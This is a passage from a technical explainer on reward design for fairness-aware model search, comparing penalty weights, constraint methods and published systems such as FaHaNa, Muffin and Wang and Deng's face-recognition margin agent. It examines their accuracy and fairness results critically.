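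The most direct way to set the penalty weight is to ask the lender how much accuracy it would give up to reduce the gap by one point. Few lenders can answer confidently, but they can try several weights instead. If the program stores accuracy and gap separately, it can quickly recalculate the rewards for each weight and re-rank the configurations already trained, without a new search. A new search is worthwhile only when a new weight favors a region that the agent has hardly explored.

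Tuning the weight to meet a particular target takes more computation. Bender and colleagues typically needed seven searches to reach a desired speed with the exponent reward, and they had to tune again after changing the search space or the algorithm. Ramirez and colleagues also count seven training runs in an example where half of a network's weights had to be zero. In the lender's case, no amount of tuning would be enough for a limit of 0.04. A weight of 1 gives B, which breaks the limit, and a weight of 2 gives C. Repeatedly halving the interval between these weights converges on 1.25 without ever giving the lender D.

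### A fixed negative reward for breaking a limit

To enforce a limit, the program can give every violation the same low reward:

R = accuracy if gap ≤ 0.04, and −1 otherwise

This puts D first and ranks every classifier within the limit above every classifier outside it. The searches by Sheng and colleagues give the −1 to networks that are too inaccurate or, in FaHaNa, too slow. They keep the fairness gap in the weighted part of the reward, so neither search enforces a fairness limit.

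This rule gives the same reward to a configuration that barely breaks the limit as to one that breaks it badly. A and B both get −1, although B is only one point over. If every configuration in the first hundred episodes breaks the limit, the baseline is also −1, R − b is always zero, and the agent learns nothing. An agent that starts far over the limit would search at random until it happened to find a configuration within it.

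The size of the drop can also steer the agent away from settings that break the limit only occasionally. Training involves some randomness, so the settings that produced D might sometimes produce a gap above 0.04. Let p be the share of runs in which that happens, and suppose the settings behind C never break the limit. D's average reward is then 0.80 × (1 − p) − p, which falls below C's 0.78 once p is above about 1.1%. The agent will then learn to avoid D, even though a lender could discard the occasional bad run and keep a good one.

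Bender and colleagues saw this kind of caution in searches with a time limit. When the penalty for slow networks was too harsh, their controller avoided risk and chose networks that were faster than necessary and less accurate. They replaced the reward with one that penalises distance from the target in either direction:

R = accuracy − c × |T/T₀ − 1|

This produced networks close to the target time without repeated tuning. A fairness version could subtract c × |gap − 0.04| from the reward, and it would select D for any c above 6. But it would also penalize a classifier for having a gap of 1 point when 4 are allowed, and there is no reason to do that. Penalizing extra speed makes more sense, because a network that is faster than it needs to be has probably given up accuracy.

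A one-sided penalty makes more sense for fairness:

R = accuracy − c × max(0, gap − 0.04)

This penalty applies only to the part of the gap above the limit. B now gets a lower reward than D when c is above 3, and the agent can learn from the rewards that B is closer to the limit than A. Ramirez and colleagues regard penalties on violations as a principled way to handle constraints and exclude such penalties from their criticism of fixed weights.

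Even this reward doesn't guarantee that the limit holds. At c = 4, a classifier with an accuracy of 0.81 and a gap of 0.041 gets a reward of 0.806, slightly more than D. The ordinary weighted penalty is much weaker. At c = 1.3 it ranks C first among the five, but a new configuration with an accuracy of 0.94 and a gap of 0.12 would beat C by almost two hundredths. *Achieving Constraints in Neural Networks* (2023) gives this weakness as one reason for replacing fixed penalties in neural network training, since they don't guarantee that a violation stays below a chosen threshold.

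The lender can avoid much of this by separating the reward from the final choice of classifier. Whatever reward the agent learns from, the program can keep a record of every classifier it has trained and return the most accurate one within the limit. If the agent tried D once in episode 40 and never went back, D is still in the record. The returned classifier is guaranteed to meet the limit only on the validation data.

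### The reduction in gap since the last step

An agent that changes a setting during training can earn its reward by making the gap smaller:

R at step t = gap before the step − gap after the step

Wang and Deng reward their face recognition agent in this way. It gets feedback after every action, so it can tell which changes helped.

Suppose training takes the lender's model from A to B and then to C. The rewards are 0.07 and 0.04, which add up to 0.11, the whole reduction in the gap from 0.12 to 0.01. The middle values always cancel out, so the agent can't gain by widening the gap and closing it again. But if the program ignored negative rewards, the agent could alternate between A and B and collect 0.07 every time it returned to B.

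This reward does not include accuracy, so moving from C to the constant classifier adds another 0.01 to the reward even though accuracy falls by 8 points. Wang and Deng's agent controls only the margins, while ordinary training still teaches the network to recognise faces correctly. That gives some protection against a useless model, but the agent is not rewarded for preserving accuracy. The lender could instead reward the change in (accuracy − c × gap). Over a whole episode, these changes add up to the final weighted reward minus the initial one, so the thresholds of 0.29, 1.25 and 8 apply again.

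The form suits sequential problems. In a search that trains every configuration from scratch, B would receive +0.07 if it came after A and −0.04 if it came after C. With REINFORCE, this dependence on order would not bias the agent, because the previous gap acts as a baseline. But a baseline from a single trial is very noisy, so a moving average is better.

### A penalty weight that rises while the limit is broken

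With a Lagrange multiplier, the lender sets the limit and the program finds the weight. The reward is

R = accuracy − c × (gap − 0.04)

and from time to time the program updates c with a step size ρ:

c ← max(0, c + ρ × (gap − 0.04))

The weight rises while the gap is above the limit and falls while the gap is below it, but the weight never becomes negative. If ρ is zero, c keeps its initial value and the reward includes an ordinary weighted penalty.

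Ramirez and colleagues tested 20 fixed weights with a required average probability of 70%. All of them missed the target, though a finer set might have included one that worked. They also tried the same 20 values as step sizes for a multiplier. Fifteen hit the target, and the other five were too small for the weight to grow in time. At the target, the classifier was 84% accurate, compared with 74% for the fixed weight that came closest. Each run with a multiplier took about 5% longer. If the multiplier never stops growing, the limit may be impossible to meet.

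These tests trained a model directly by gradient descent, which is easier than guiding an agent through separate configurations. Suppose the lender starts with c = 0 and ρ = 1, and the agent always finds the best configuration for the current weight before the next update. The agent begins with A, whose gap is 0.08 over the limit, so c rises by 0.08 with each update. After four updates c is 0.32 and the agent switches to B. B is only 0.01 over, so it takes more than 90 further updates for c to pass 1.25. The agent then switches to C, c drops by 0.03, and B is best again. After that, the agent alternates between them, with about three rounds of B for every round of C.

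The average gap over these rounds is exactly 0.04, but B breaks the limit and C is less accurate than D. The agent never settles on D, because for every value of c one of the others has a higher reward. The lender could pick B or C at random for each applicant, with probabilities of 75% and 25%. That would give an accuracy of 0.8175, higher than D's, and an average gap of at most 0.04. However, identical applicants could then get different decisions. Weerts and colleagues consider such randomness undesirable in many real applications.

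Multipliers are known to oscillate. Ramirez and colleagues damp the oscillation with a PI controller, which makes c respond to the current violation as well as the accumulated total. In their example with cos x and sin x, plain updates do not converge, but damped updates find the right answer at every limit they tested. Damping can't recover D in the lender's search, because the agent still maximises a weighted sum at each moment. Either the one-sided penalty or choosing from the stored list can recover it.

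A changing weight also makes learning harder for the agent. Each time c rises, every configuration above the limit receives a lower reward, so a baseline computed from older rewards is temporarily too high and makes good choices look worse than they are. The program can reduce this problem by changing c slowly and recalculating stored rewards with the current weight.

### Choosing among trade-offs

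A lender may want to see which trade-offs are possible before fixing a weight or a limit. Weerts and colleagues point out that limits are hard to set in advance. The 80% rule comes from a narrow area of US labour law, and EU anti-discrimination law depends heavily on context. If the limit changes later, a lender with the whole Pareto frontier can pick another classifier from it, but one who searched under a single constraint may have to start again.

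To map the frontier completely, a search needs a formula that can reach points like D. Wei and Niethammer recommend Chebyshev scalarisation, which looks at how far a classifier falls short on each measure and counts only the worse of the two. With 0.85 as the best accuracy and zero as the best gap, the reward is

R = −max(0.85 − accuracy, k × gap)

At k = 1.5 the rewards are −0.18 for A, −0.075 for B, −0.07 for C, −0.0525 for D and −0.15 for the constant classifier. D comes first because it isn't very bad at either thing. Changing k now reaches every classifier in the example:

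| k | Highest reward |
|---|---|
| below 0.17 | A |
| 0.17 to 1 | B |
| 1 to 2 | D |
| 2 to 15 | C |
| above 15 | Constant |

The formula takes no more computation than a weighted sum, but it can tie two classifiers that are equal on the worse measure, even if one is better on the other measure. Evenly spaced weights also tend to give clusters of similar classifiers, so Wei and Niethammer space them roughly evenly on a logarithmic scale. *Double Fairness Policy Learning* (2026) uses a version with a built-in order for breaking ties. The paper looks for decision rules that are fair both in the actions they assign and in the outcomes that follow, and it too reports that weighted sums miss parts of the frontier.

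The lender must still pick one point. *Multi-Objective Bayesian Optimization with Active Preference Learning* (2023) presents a method that learns a user's preferences during the search instead of requiring a weight at the start. One of its tests tunes a single setting, with 201 possible values, that controls the balance between accuracy and fairness in a logistic regression. Comparing specific classifiers is easier than stating an exchange rate between accuracy and fairness, and the comparisons can also show that the reward has the wrong form. If the lender prefers B to both A and C, a weight c between 0.29 and 1.25 fits. If the lender prefers D to both B and C, no weight fits, because preferring D to B requires c to be above 2 and preferring D to C requires it to be below 0.8.

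Tanji, Vaiter and Laguel (2026), in *Fairness-Informed Pareto Optimization*, question whether accuracy and gap are the right axes for the frontier. They use each group's results as the axes instead. A classifier is on this frontier if no other classifier could improve the results for one group without making them worse for another. In logistic regressions on three samples of employment data, with men and women as the groups, they found that a fairness penalty moved the models well away from this frontier.

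To see how this happens in the lender's example, suppose the gaps for A, B, C and D are differences in accuracy between two groups of equal size.

| Classifier | Better-served group | Other group |
|---|---|---|
| A | 91% | 79% |
| B | 85.5% | 80.5% |
| C | 78.5% | 77.5% |
| D | 81.75% | 78.25% |

B is more accurate than C and D for both groups, so choosing D under the limit of 0.04 would leave everyone with a less accurate classifier.

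Tanji and colleagues' method, BADR, is bilevel, meaning that it nests one optimisation problem inside another, as hyperparameter tuning does. With θ for the model's parameters and v₁ and v₂ for group weights that add up to 1:

θ*(v) = the θ with the lowest v₁ × error in group 1 + v₂ × error in group 2

v* = the v for which θ*(v) is least unfair

Under mild conditions, the inner problem always gives a model on the frontier between groups. The outer problem then moves along that frontier to the point that does best on the chosen fairness measure. BADR uses gradients instead of a reinforcement learning agent, so it needs a smooth substitute for a gap based on yes-or-no decisions. In tests with seven fairness measures, it did better on the chosen measure than other methods that stay on the frontier, without losing test accuracy.

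Among A to D, only A and B are on the frontier between groups, and the same rule would choose B because its gap is smaller. A lender who insists on a gap below 0.04 would need to find a configuration outside these four or accept lower accuracy for both groups.

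## Searches over network architectures and combinations of models

Few published systems use reinforcement learning to design a classifier under a reward that includes a fairness gap. One research group built three of them: FaHaNa (2022), Muffin (2023), and BiaslessNAS (2024), whose two penalty weights appeared in the previous section. All three design classifiers that diagnose skin diseases from photographs, and they use REINFORCE to train a controller like Zoph and Le's.

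### FaHaNa

FaHaNa searches for networks small enough to run on a phone or a Raspberry Pi, a single-board computer. The networks classify five skin diseases, and the two groups are patients with light and dark skin. Sheng and colleagues took the light-skin photographs from ISIC 2019, a large public collection, and the dark-skin ones from two online atlases. Some of the gap between the groups could therefore come from differences between the collections, such as lighting or image quality.

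The unfairness score U, the same as in BiaslessNAS, sums the absolute differences between each group's accuracy and overall accuracy. With two groups, it equals the gap between their accuracies. MobileNetV2, a popular small network designed by hand, correctly classifies 81.27% of the light-skin photographs, 58.02% of the dark-skin ones and 81.05% overall, so its score is 0.2325. Overall accuracy is close to light-skin accuracy because only about 1% of the photographs show dark skin.

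The reward is A − U, where A is overall accuracy and both weights are 1. A network that is too slow or falls short of a required accuracy gets −1 instead. The small share of dark-skin photographs gives this reward an odd property. Call that share p, and suppose the network is less accurate on dark skin. Then A = (1 − p) × A_light + p × A_dark, and U = A_light − A_dark, so

R = A − U = (1 + p) × A_dark − p × A_light

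When p is 0.01, the reward nearly equals the accuracy on dark skin. For MobileNetV2, the reward is 0.578 and the dark-skin accuracy is 0.580. Better accuracy on light skin lowers the reward very slightly, because it widens the gap by more than it raises the average. Only the required minimum accuracy keeps the agent from choosing models that do poorly on light skin, which 99% of the patients have.

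To save time, the agent designs only the later layers of the network. Sheng and colleagues passed light-skin and dark-skin photographs through a trained MobileNetV2 and compared the results after each layer. The two groups looked similar up to about layer 12 and differed more after that. FaHaNa turns this into a rule:

1. It measures the difference between the groups after every layer.
2. It finds the first layer where the difference exceeds half of the maximum.
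3. It freezes everything before that layer, keeping the trained weights, and lets the agent redesign the rest.

The agent either skips each remaining block or chooses one of four block types, a filter size and a number of filters. Freezing cuts the number of possible designs from about 10¹⁹ to 10⁹. Sheng and colleagues added the fairness term to MONAS, an earlier multi-objective search, and compared it with FaHaNa over the same number of episodes. A network is "valid" if its reward is not −1.

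| Time limit on the network | Search | Valid networks | Search time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tight | MONAS | 27.50% | 104 h 45 min |
| Tight | FaHaNa | 71.05% | 57 h 10 min |
| Relaxed | MONAS | 33.33% | 177 h 15 min |
| Relaxed | FaHaNa | 95.23% | 66 h 20 min |

FaHaNa is 1.83 times as fast under the tight limit and 2.67 times as fast under the relaxed one. Its advantage per valid network is larger, at about 4.7 and 7.6 times. The comparison doesn't include the fairness of the networks each search found, so it can't show that freezing is harmless. An early layer might discard fine detail that matters mainly for diagnosing dark skin, even if its output looks similar for both groups.

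The agent had 500 episodes, and the photographs were split into 60% for training, 20% for validation and 20% for testing. The paper highlights two of the resulting networks.

| Network | Parameters | Accuracy | Light skin | Dark skin | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 2.2 million | 81.05% | 81.27% | 58.02% | 0.2325 |
| FaHaNa-Small | 0.4 million | 81.28% | 81.46% | 61.73% | 0.1973 |
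| ResNet-50 | 23.5 million | 83.81% | 83.98% | 65.43% | 0.1855 |
| FaHaNa-Fair | 5.5 million | 84.06% | 84.22% | 66.67% | 0.1755 |

Both do slightly better on both groups than the hand-designed network above them, so neither narrows the gap by doing worse on patients with light skin. The fairness gains are small. If the dark-skin test group contains only 81 photographs, as the reported percentages imply, FaHaNa-Small's advantage there is about three photographs. The savings in size and speed are much clearer. FaHaNa-Small takes 0.34 seconds per photograph on a Raspberry Pi, compared with 1.94 seconds for MobileNetV2.

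### More data for the smaller group

The same paper includes a simpler remedy. Sheng and colleagues retrained six networks with five times more dark-skin data and left their architectures alone.

| Network | Unfairness before | Unfairness after | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| FaHaNa-Small | 0.1973 | 0.1365 | +0.74 points |
| MobileNetV2 | 0.2325 | 0.1528 | +1.09 points |
| MnasNet 1.0 | 0.2913 | 0.1585 | −0.51 points |
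| ProxylessNAS (mobile) | 0.3094 | 0.1467 | +0.26 points |
| MobileNetV3 (small) | 0.3253 | 0.1923 | +0.17 points |
| MnasNet 0.5 | 0.4521 | 0.1824 | +0.70 points |

Adding data to balance the training set narrows MobileNetV2's gap by 8.0 points, while replacing the network with FaHaNa-Small narrows it by 3.5. Balancing also takes one training run instead of a search lasting days. After balancing, all five other networks have a smaller gap than FaHaNa-Small had without balancing.

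Balancing also removes most of the differences between architectures, reducing the range of the six scores from 25 points to less than 6. ProxylessNAS moves from fourth place to second. Much of the apparent unfairness of the architectures therefore came from differences in how well each network coped with having very few dark-skin examples.

FaHaNa-Small also benefits from balancing the data and remains the fairest of the six networks, so the two remedies can be combined, although their effects overlap. Changing both the network and the data narrows MobileNetV2's gap by 9.6 points, less than the 11.5-point sum of the separate improvements. A hospital with this problem should fix the data first, then search for an architecture if it still needs a fairer network or needs a smaller one.

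Sheng and colleagues argue that architecture can matter more than data. In their example, MnasNet 0.5 had an unfairness score of 0.2280 even with five times the dark-skin data, while ResNet-18 had 0.1820 without any extra. But in the balancing table, MnasNet 0.5 scores 0.1824, almost the same as ResNet-18, which has about twelve times as many parameters.

In BiaslessNAS, the same team's direct successor to FaHaNa, the agent chooses both the network architecture and the share of each training batch that comes from each demographic group. A smaller group never gets a larger share than a bigger one. The training loss then compensates for any remaining imbalance, so if a batch of 32 photographs has 24 of light skin and 8 of dark skin, each dark-skin photograph counts three times as much as a light-skin one.

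Sheng and colleagues tested the parts separately:

| Version | Accuracy | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 81.05% | 0.2325 |
| MobileNetV2, fairness-aware training | 81.34% | 0.2105 |
| MobileNetV2, fairness-aware training and data | 82.14% | 0.1528 |
| Architecture search alone | 84.06% | 0.1755 |
| All three | 84.24% | 0.1514 |

With the training and data fixes in place, architecture search adds 2.1 points of accuracy but narrows the gap by only 0.14 points. That difference is too small to be meaningful, because the score of 0.1514 is an average over five models with a standard deviation of 0.0226. Sheng and colleagues conclude that a search without these fixes may fail to optimise fairness.

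Three of the five rows repeat FaHaNa's results to the last digit, so these figures aren't an independent check on it. The FaHaNa paper also attributes the 0.1528 to data balancing alone, without any special training. The main comparison in the BiaslessNAS paper gives MobileNetV2 a score of 0.2264, although it describes that network as having both fixes too. The full search reduces unfairness by 33% relative to 0.2264, which is the improvement the paper reports, but by 1% relative to 0.1528.

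The version with the heavier fairness penalty did better on the score, at 0.0779. With dark skin in 1% of the photographs, its weights of 0.2 for accuracy and 0.8 for unfairness give

R ≈ 0.8 × A_dark − 0.6 × A_light

This reward goes up when the network gets worse at diagnosing light skin. The fairer network is 2.6 points more accurate on dark skin than the version with the lighter penalty and 4.8 points less accurate on light skin, so about two thirds of the narrowing comes from the loss to light-skin patients. (A later section deals with levelling down.)

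### Muffin

A classifier that is fair across skin tones may still be unfair across age groups. For Muffin, Sheng and colleagues divided the ISIC 2019 photographs by sex, age and body site. Accuracy differed by about 3 points between men and women, but by up to 36 points between age groups and 45 points between body sites.

They tried to narrow these gaps with data balancing and with a fairer training loss, but improving the score for one attribute tended to worsen the other, which they compare to a seesaw. For a small version of MobileNetV3, one of the standard methods improved the age score by 21% but worsened the body-site score by 2%. Some networks also seemed to have reached a limit. Neither method could improve DenseNet121's body-site score, which was already the best among the networks they tested.

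The paper shows that one gap can widen as another narrows, but it does not isolate the cause. One likely reason is that every photograph belongs to both an age group and a body-site group. If most photographs of the oldest patients show the face, giving those patients more weight in training also gives faces more weight, and the network learns relatively less from photographs of feet. If it was already better at faces than feet, the gap by body site widens while the gap by age narrows.

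Muffin combines several trained networks, because two networks with similar accuracy can make different mistakes. For 15.93% of the photographs in body-site groups with low accuracy, either ResNet-18 or DenseNet121 was correct, but not both. A perfect rule for choosing between the two networks would classify all of these photographs correctly.

In Muffin, the agent selects networks from a pool and designs a small network, called the head, that turns their outputs into one diagnosis. It chooses the number, sizes and activation functions of the head's layers. Muffin then trains only the head and leaves the large networks unchanged, so each episode takes little compute.

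The head trains only on photographs from groups with low accuracy, because the large networks rarely disagree about the others. A photograph gets one point for each low-accuracy group it belongs to, and a group's weight is the average over its photographs. If 40 out of 100 photographs in a low-accuracy age group also show a low-accuracy body site, that age group has a weight of 1.4. This makes mistakes count for more on patients who belong to two such groups. In a separate test, this weighting gave lower unfairness by both age and body site than training the same head on the original data.

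The reward adds up one ratio for each attribute:

R = A / U_age + A / U_site

The sum also favours the attribute with the lower unfairness score. ResNet-18 scores 0.26 for age and 0.43 for body site, so a small reduction in the age score adds about 2.7 times as much reward as an equal reduction in the body-site score. If the age score fell to 0.20 while the body-site score rose to 0.55, the reward would increase from 5.0 to 5.5 at the same accuracy, even though total unfairness had increased. The formula can therefore reward improving one attribute at the expense of another, which Muffin is meant to avoid.

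The search ran for 500 episodes. The next table compares four networks with the combinations Muffin built from them. The rewards come from applying the formula to the rounded scores.

| Network or combination | Accuracy | Age | Body site | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShuffleNetV2 | 77.21% | 0.36 | 0.45 | 3.9 |
| ShuffleNetV2 + DenseNet121 | 80.55% | 0.29 | 0.44 | 4.6 |
| MobileNetV3 (small) | 76.19% | 0.38 | 0.54 | 3.4 |
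| MobileNetV3 (small) + ResNet-34 | 81.77% | 0.28 | 0.43 | 4.8 |
| DenseNet121 | 81.83% | 0.31 | 0.36 | 4.9 |
| DenseNet121 + DenseNet201 | 81.93% | 0.26 | 0.35 | 5.5 |
| ResNet-18 | 81.28% | 0.26 | 0.43 | 5.0 |
| ResNet-18 + DenseNet121 | 82.10% | 0.24 | 0.39 | 5.5 |

Every combination is more accurate than the network it started from and fairer on both attributes. This is an improvement on the standard methods, but the starting network is an easy baseline to beat. DenseNet121 alone has a higher reward than ShuffleNetV2 and DenseNet121 together. It is also more accurate, much fairer by body site and only slightly less fair by age. Anyone who already has both networks would therefore do better to use DenseNet121 alone.

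Combining ResNet-18 with DenseNet121 produces a system that is more accurate and fairer by age than either network alone. It is less fair by body site than DenseNet121, scoring 0.39 against 0.36, where lower is fairer. Muffin reduced the trade-off between fairness by age and fairness by body site but did not remove it, and the paper presents separate networks for people who care most about one or the other. Adding a third or fourth large network made the system larger without increasing the reward.

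The scores for age and body site aren't on the same scale, because each is a sum over groups and there are nine body sites but only six age groups. Sheng and colleagues call body site the harder attribute because its lowest score is 0.29, compared with 0.22 for age. At those scores, the average distance between a group's accuracy and overall accuracy is 3.2 points for body site and 3.7 for age.

The version tuned for body site combines ResNet-50 with a large MobileNetV3. On photographs of the side of the torso, it was right whenever at least one network was right. On photographs of the mouth and genitals, it correctly classified many that only one network had gotten right, but it misclassified some that both had gotten right.

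### Muffin's results by skin tone

Sheng and colleagues repeated the experiment on Fitzpatrick17K, a set of clinical photographs with labels for skin tone, this time using skin tone and type of disease as the attributes. Muffin improved both unfairness scores. The selected combination was more accurate than ResNet-18 for the groups labelled white and medium, but less accurate for the group labelled black. Sheng and colleagues considered this a success because the model maintained overall accuracy and became "much fairer".

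The score allows this because it measures only each group's distance from the overall accuracy and ignores the direction. Take three groups of equal size, with made-up accuracies:

| | Group 1 | Group 2 | Group 3 | Overall | Unfairness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 60% | 62% | 70% | 64% | 0.12 |
| After | 62% | 64% | 66% | 64% | 0.04 |

The score improves by two thirds and overall accuracy stays the same, while group 3 loses 4 points.

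Something similar may have happened in Muffin. *FairCompressAgent* (Guo and Shi, 2026) used the same collection with a different network, which did better on dark skin than on light skin. If ResNet-18 also did best on the black group, Muffin narrowed the gap partly by making that group's diagnoses worse. Training the head only on groups with low accuracy could easily have this effect, because the group that starts out ahead contributes nothing to the training. A reader who saw only the improved skin-tone score would probably assume that black patients had benefited.

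### What came after FaHaNa and Muffin

BiaslessNAS replaced FaHaNa within the same research group, but most later systems have dropped the reinforcement learning controller. *FL-NAS* (Qin, Hu and colleagues, 2024) instead uses the language model GPT-4 to propose networks. Each prompt contains the best design so far, its speed, its accuracy for every group, and instructions to improve fairness without losing accuracy. After about ten rounds and three to five hours on one GPU, the search produced a network with 73.20% accuracy and an unfairness score of 0.0306, compared with 71.73% and 0.2570 for FaHaNa-Fair in the same test.

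This doesn't show that GPT-4 searches better than a reinforcement learning agent. The FaHaNa agent designed its network to be fair across skin tones, but Qin and colleagues tested it on groups defined by sex and age. They also used only 5,000 photographs and kept a tenth of them for testing. Their unfairness formula averages accuracy differences, so it can't exceed 1, yet their sample prompt lists a score of 1.2983. Other measures improved far less. On equalized odds, where lower is fairer, FaHaNa-Fair scored 0.1247 and the new network 0.0995. The most accurate GPT-4 design scored 0.1711, worse than both.

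Bayesian optimisation is the more common replacement. It fits a model that quickly predicts how well untried configurations will do, and uses the predictions to choose which one to train next. In *Rethinking Bias Mitigation*, Dooley, Dickerson and colleagues (2022) used it to search over face recognition networks together with their training settings. They first trained 355 combinations of 29 existing architectures and different settings. Among the reasonably accurate models, error and the gap between men and women were only weakly correlated, at 0.11 on one dataset and 0.29 on the other, so picking the most accurate network would not reliably have given a fair one.

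Dooley and colleagues' search did better than standard bias mitigation methods. On one dataset, the best existing architecture had an error of 3.56% and a gap of 0.27, measured by how far down a ranked list of faces the right person appears. Three standard methods all increased both numbers. The network from the search had an error of 3.66% and a gap of 0.23. Adding one of the standard methods to it reduced the gap to 0.18 but raised the error to 4.95%.

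Dooley and colleagues trained on equal numbers of men and women from the start, so the differences that remained had causes other than a shortage of data from one group. Their result therefore doesn't contradict FaHaNa's balancing table, where changing the data helped more than changing the network. Together, the two studies suggest that architecture search is most useful after the data has been balanced.

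Das and Dooley (2023), in *Fairer and More Accurate Tabular Models Through NAS*, applied the same approach to tables of personal data, which are closer to a lender's records. They searched over the number and size of layers, along with settings such as the learning rate. Searching for accuracy alone produced much less fair models, while including fairness reduced accuracy little or not at all. They ran into two problems described in the previous section: many of the simplest networks converged to a trivial solution on imbalanced data, and a fairness measure based on a ratio made the optimisation numerically unstable.

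In *MoENAS*, Mecharbat, Marchisio and colleagues (2025) also greatly reduced the accuracy gap between skin tones. Their networks detect whether a photograph contains a person. Each of nine layers has one to eight interchangeable parts, called experts, and a router sends each image feature to one of them. The search chooses the number of experts in each layer. It trained 127 networks in about 299 GPU-hours and found one with a gap of 5.6 points between the lightest and darkest of ten skin tones. Existing small networks had an average gap of 14.1 points, and the best of them had 9.2. The new network was also more accurate for all ten skin tones than any network they compared it with individually.

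Those figures are probably too optimistic, because the search's goals included test accuracy and fairness across skin tones. There was no separate audit set for checking the chosen network.

Mecharbat and colleagues also found that larger networks tended to be more accurate but less fair. In the FaHaNa paper, Sheng and colleagues had found that larger networks within the same family were usually fairer. One exception in their results was ResNet-34, which has nearly twice as many parameters as ResNet-18 but had a larger gap (0.2397 compared with 0.2155). Like the other settings, network size is not a reliable guide to fairness.

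Guo and Shi's system, the most recent of these, compresses a trained network instead of designing a new one, and a language model picks the compression settings. The user sets limits on lost precision, the fairness gap and, if needed, storage, instead of combining them in a weighted reward. The program then returns the smallest network that meets those limits. When the user asked only that fairness get no worse and precision fall by at most one point, the system reduced storage by 60% and slightly improved both precision and fairness. When the user required a gap of at most 0.20, none of the 40 available configurations qualified. The lowest gap was 0.2168, so the program reported which limit it had missed and by how much. An agent trained on a weighted reward would have returned its highest-scoring network without this warning.

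## Agents that adjust training margins or select input features

An agent can also leave the architecture unchanged and adjust the training or the inputs. Wang and Deng's face recognition agent changes how strictly training treats each group, and its reward depends on distances between the network's representations of faces. Khadka and Paudel's credit agent chooses which facts about a person the model may use, and its reward depends on which features it picks. Neither reward includes a gap in accuracy or approvals between groups.

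### What a margin does

A face recognition network turns each photograph into a list of numbers, which can be pictured as an arrow. During training, it also keeps a reference arrow for every person in the training set. A photograph's arrow should point close to the right person's reference arrow and away from everyone else's. If θ_y is the angle to the right person and θ_i is the angle to another person i, the network gives the right person the probability

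P = e^(s cos θ_y) / (e^(s cos θ_y) + Σ e^(s cos θ_i))

The sum is over all the other people, and s is a constant, here 60. Training minimises −log P.

ArcFace, a popular version of this loss, replaces cos θ_y with cos(θ_y + m), where m is the margin. Suppose a photograph is 40° from the right person and 55° from the only other person. Without a margin, P is almost exactly 1, so training has almost nothing left to correct. A margin of 0.3 radians, or about 17°, makes the first angle count as 57°. P drops to 0.13, so training keeps pushing the two people apart. The margin is a hyperparameter, and ArcFace normally uses the same value for every person.

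Wang and Deng found that a uniform margin does not separate all groups equally well. They trained a network with ArcFace on a common celebrity dataset and measured the angle between each person's average face and that of the most similar other person. The angle averaged 67.7° for Caucasians, 62.9° for Africans, 59.7° for Indians and 55.3° for Asians. A larger margin for the groups with smaller angles might help, but it's hard to know in advance how much larger it should be.

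### Wang and Deng's agent

*Mitigating Bias in Face Recognition using Skewness-Aware Reinforcement Learning* (Wang and Deng, 2020; preprint 2019) describes its agent as an AutoML tool, meaning one that automates the choice of training settings. The agent controls the margins for the Indian, Asian and African groups. In the ArcFace version, the Caucasian margin stays at 0.3, and the others can be 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 or 0.6. Each action keeps a group's margin the same or moves it one step up or down.

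The program computes two averages for each group, on a validation set with 500 people per group:

- "nearest", the cosine similarity between a person's average face and the most similar other person's, which should be low
- "own", the cosine similarity between a photograph and the same person's average face, which should be high

For group g, the difference from the Caucasian group is

D = | nearest_g − nearest_Caucasian | + | own_g − own_Caucasian |

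and the reward for an action is D before the action minus D after it. The agent's state includes only the first of the two differences, rounded to one of four levels.

The angles above correspond to "nearest" values of roughly 0.38 for Caucasians and 0.57 for Asians. If the "own" values are 0.80 for Caucasians and 0.73 for Asians, D is 0.26. Suppose a larger margin changes the Asian "nearest" value to 0.50 and the "own" value to 0.76. D falls to 0.16, and the agent receives a reward of 0.10. It would receive the same reward if the Asian values stayed the same and the Caucasian values worsened to 0.45 and 0.77, because the reward has no accuracy term.

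The program tries every action in every state it reaches, running one training pass for each action, and stores the results for the agent to learn from. The trained agent then adjusts the margins for a separate recognition network after each training pass.

With three groups, four margins and four levels of difference, there are at most 48 states and 144 state-action pairs. A simple table could hold these, although Wang and Deng used a small neural network. The search also takes fairly little compute. A full training run on their larger dataset takes about 44 passes, so 144 passes, one for each pair, amount to a little more than three full runs. Trying every combination of four fixed margins for three groups would take 64 full runs.

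### Results on the RFW test set

Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW) tests whether a network can tell if two photographs show the same person. It has 6,000 difficult pairs for each of the four racial groups. The networks below were trained on BUPT-Globalface, a set of 2 million photographs whose racial mix roughly matches that of the world's population. The spread is the standard deviation of accuracy across the four groups.

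| Margins during training | Caucasian | Indian | Asian | African | Spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.62% | 91.97% | 90.85% | 89.98% | 2.48 |
| None for Caucasians, agent sets the rest | 94.53% | 95.03% | 94.20% | 94.05% | 0.44 |
| 0.3 for everyone (ArcFace) | 97.37% | 95.68% | 94.55% | 93.87% | 1.53 |
| Fixed, larger for smaller groups | 97.03% | 95.58% | 94.40% | 95.18% | 1.10 |
| 0.3 for Caucasians, agent sets the rest | 97.08% | 95.63% | 95.57% | 94.87% | 0.93 |

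The last row is the most encouraging because the agent's margins improve accuracy over ArcFace by about one point for both Asian and African faces. They reduce it by 0.29 points for Caucasians and 0.05 for Indians, which could easily be chance with 6,000 pairs. The tables give one result per method, so they don't show how much the figures would vary if training were repeated.

A simple rule that gives smaller groups larger fixed margins reduces the spread from 1.53 to 1.10 without an agent, while the agent reduces it to 0.93. The rule does badly for Asian faces, which are numerous in the training set but still hard for the network to separate. The agent learned to give them larger margins.

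The second row has the smallest spread, but it's a poor choice because plain ArcFace is more accurate for Caucasian, Indian and Asian faces, by 2.84, 0.65 and 0.35 points, and only 0.18 points less accurate for African faces. Wang and Deng explain that the agent adjusts margins to bring the other groups to the same level as the Caucasian group. Caucasian faces are weakly trained when they have no margin, so large margins for the other groups would make performance unequal again. The agent therefore usually chooses smaller margins, which can make those groups less accurate too.

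Wang and Deng chose Caucasians as the reference group because they dominate existing datasets, and suggest using the most common group as the reference in other datasets. In *Consistent Instance False Positive Improves Fairness in Face Recognition*, Xu (2021) contrasts this approach with a method by Gong and others that has no reference group.

Wang and Deng repeated the test on BUPT-Balancedface, which has about 7,000 people from each group. There, the agent's margins raised Asian accuracy from 93.72% to 94.82% and African accuracy from 93.98% to 95.00%, with no loss for the other two groups. The spread fell from 1.11 to 0.73. (Both versions of the paper print 0.93, but the four accuracies give 0.73.)

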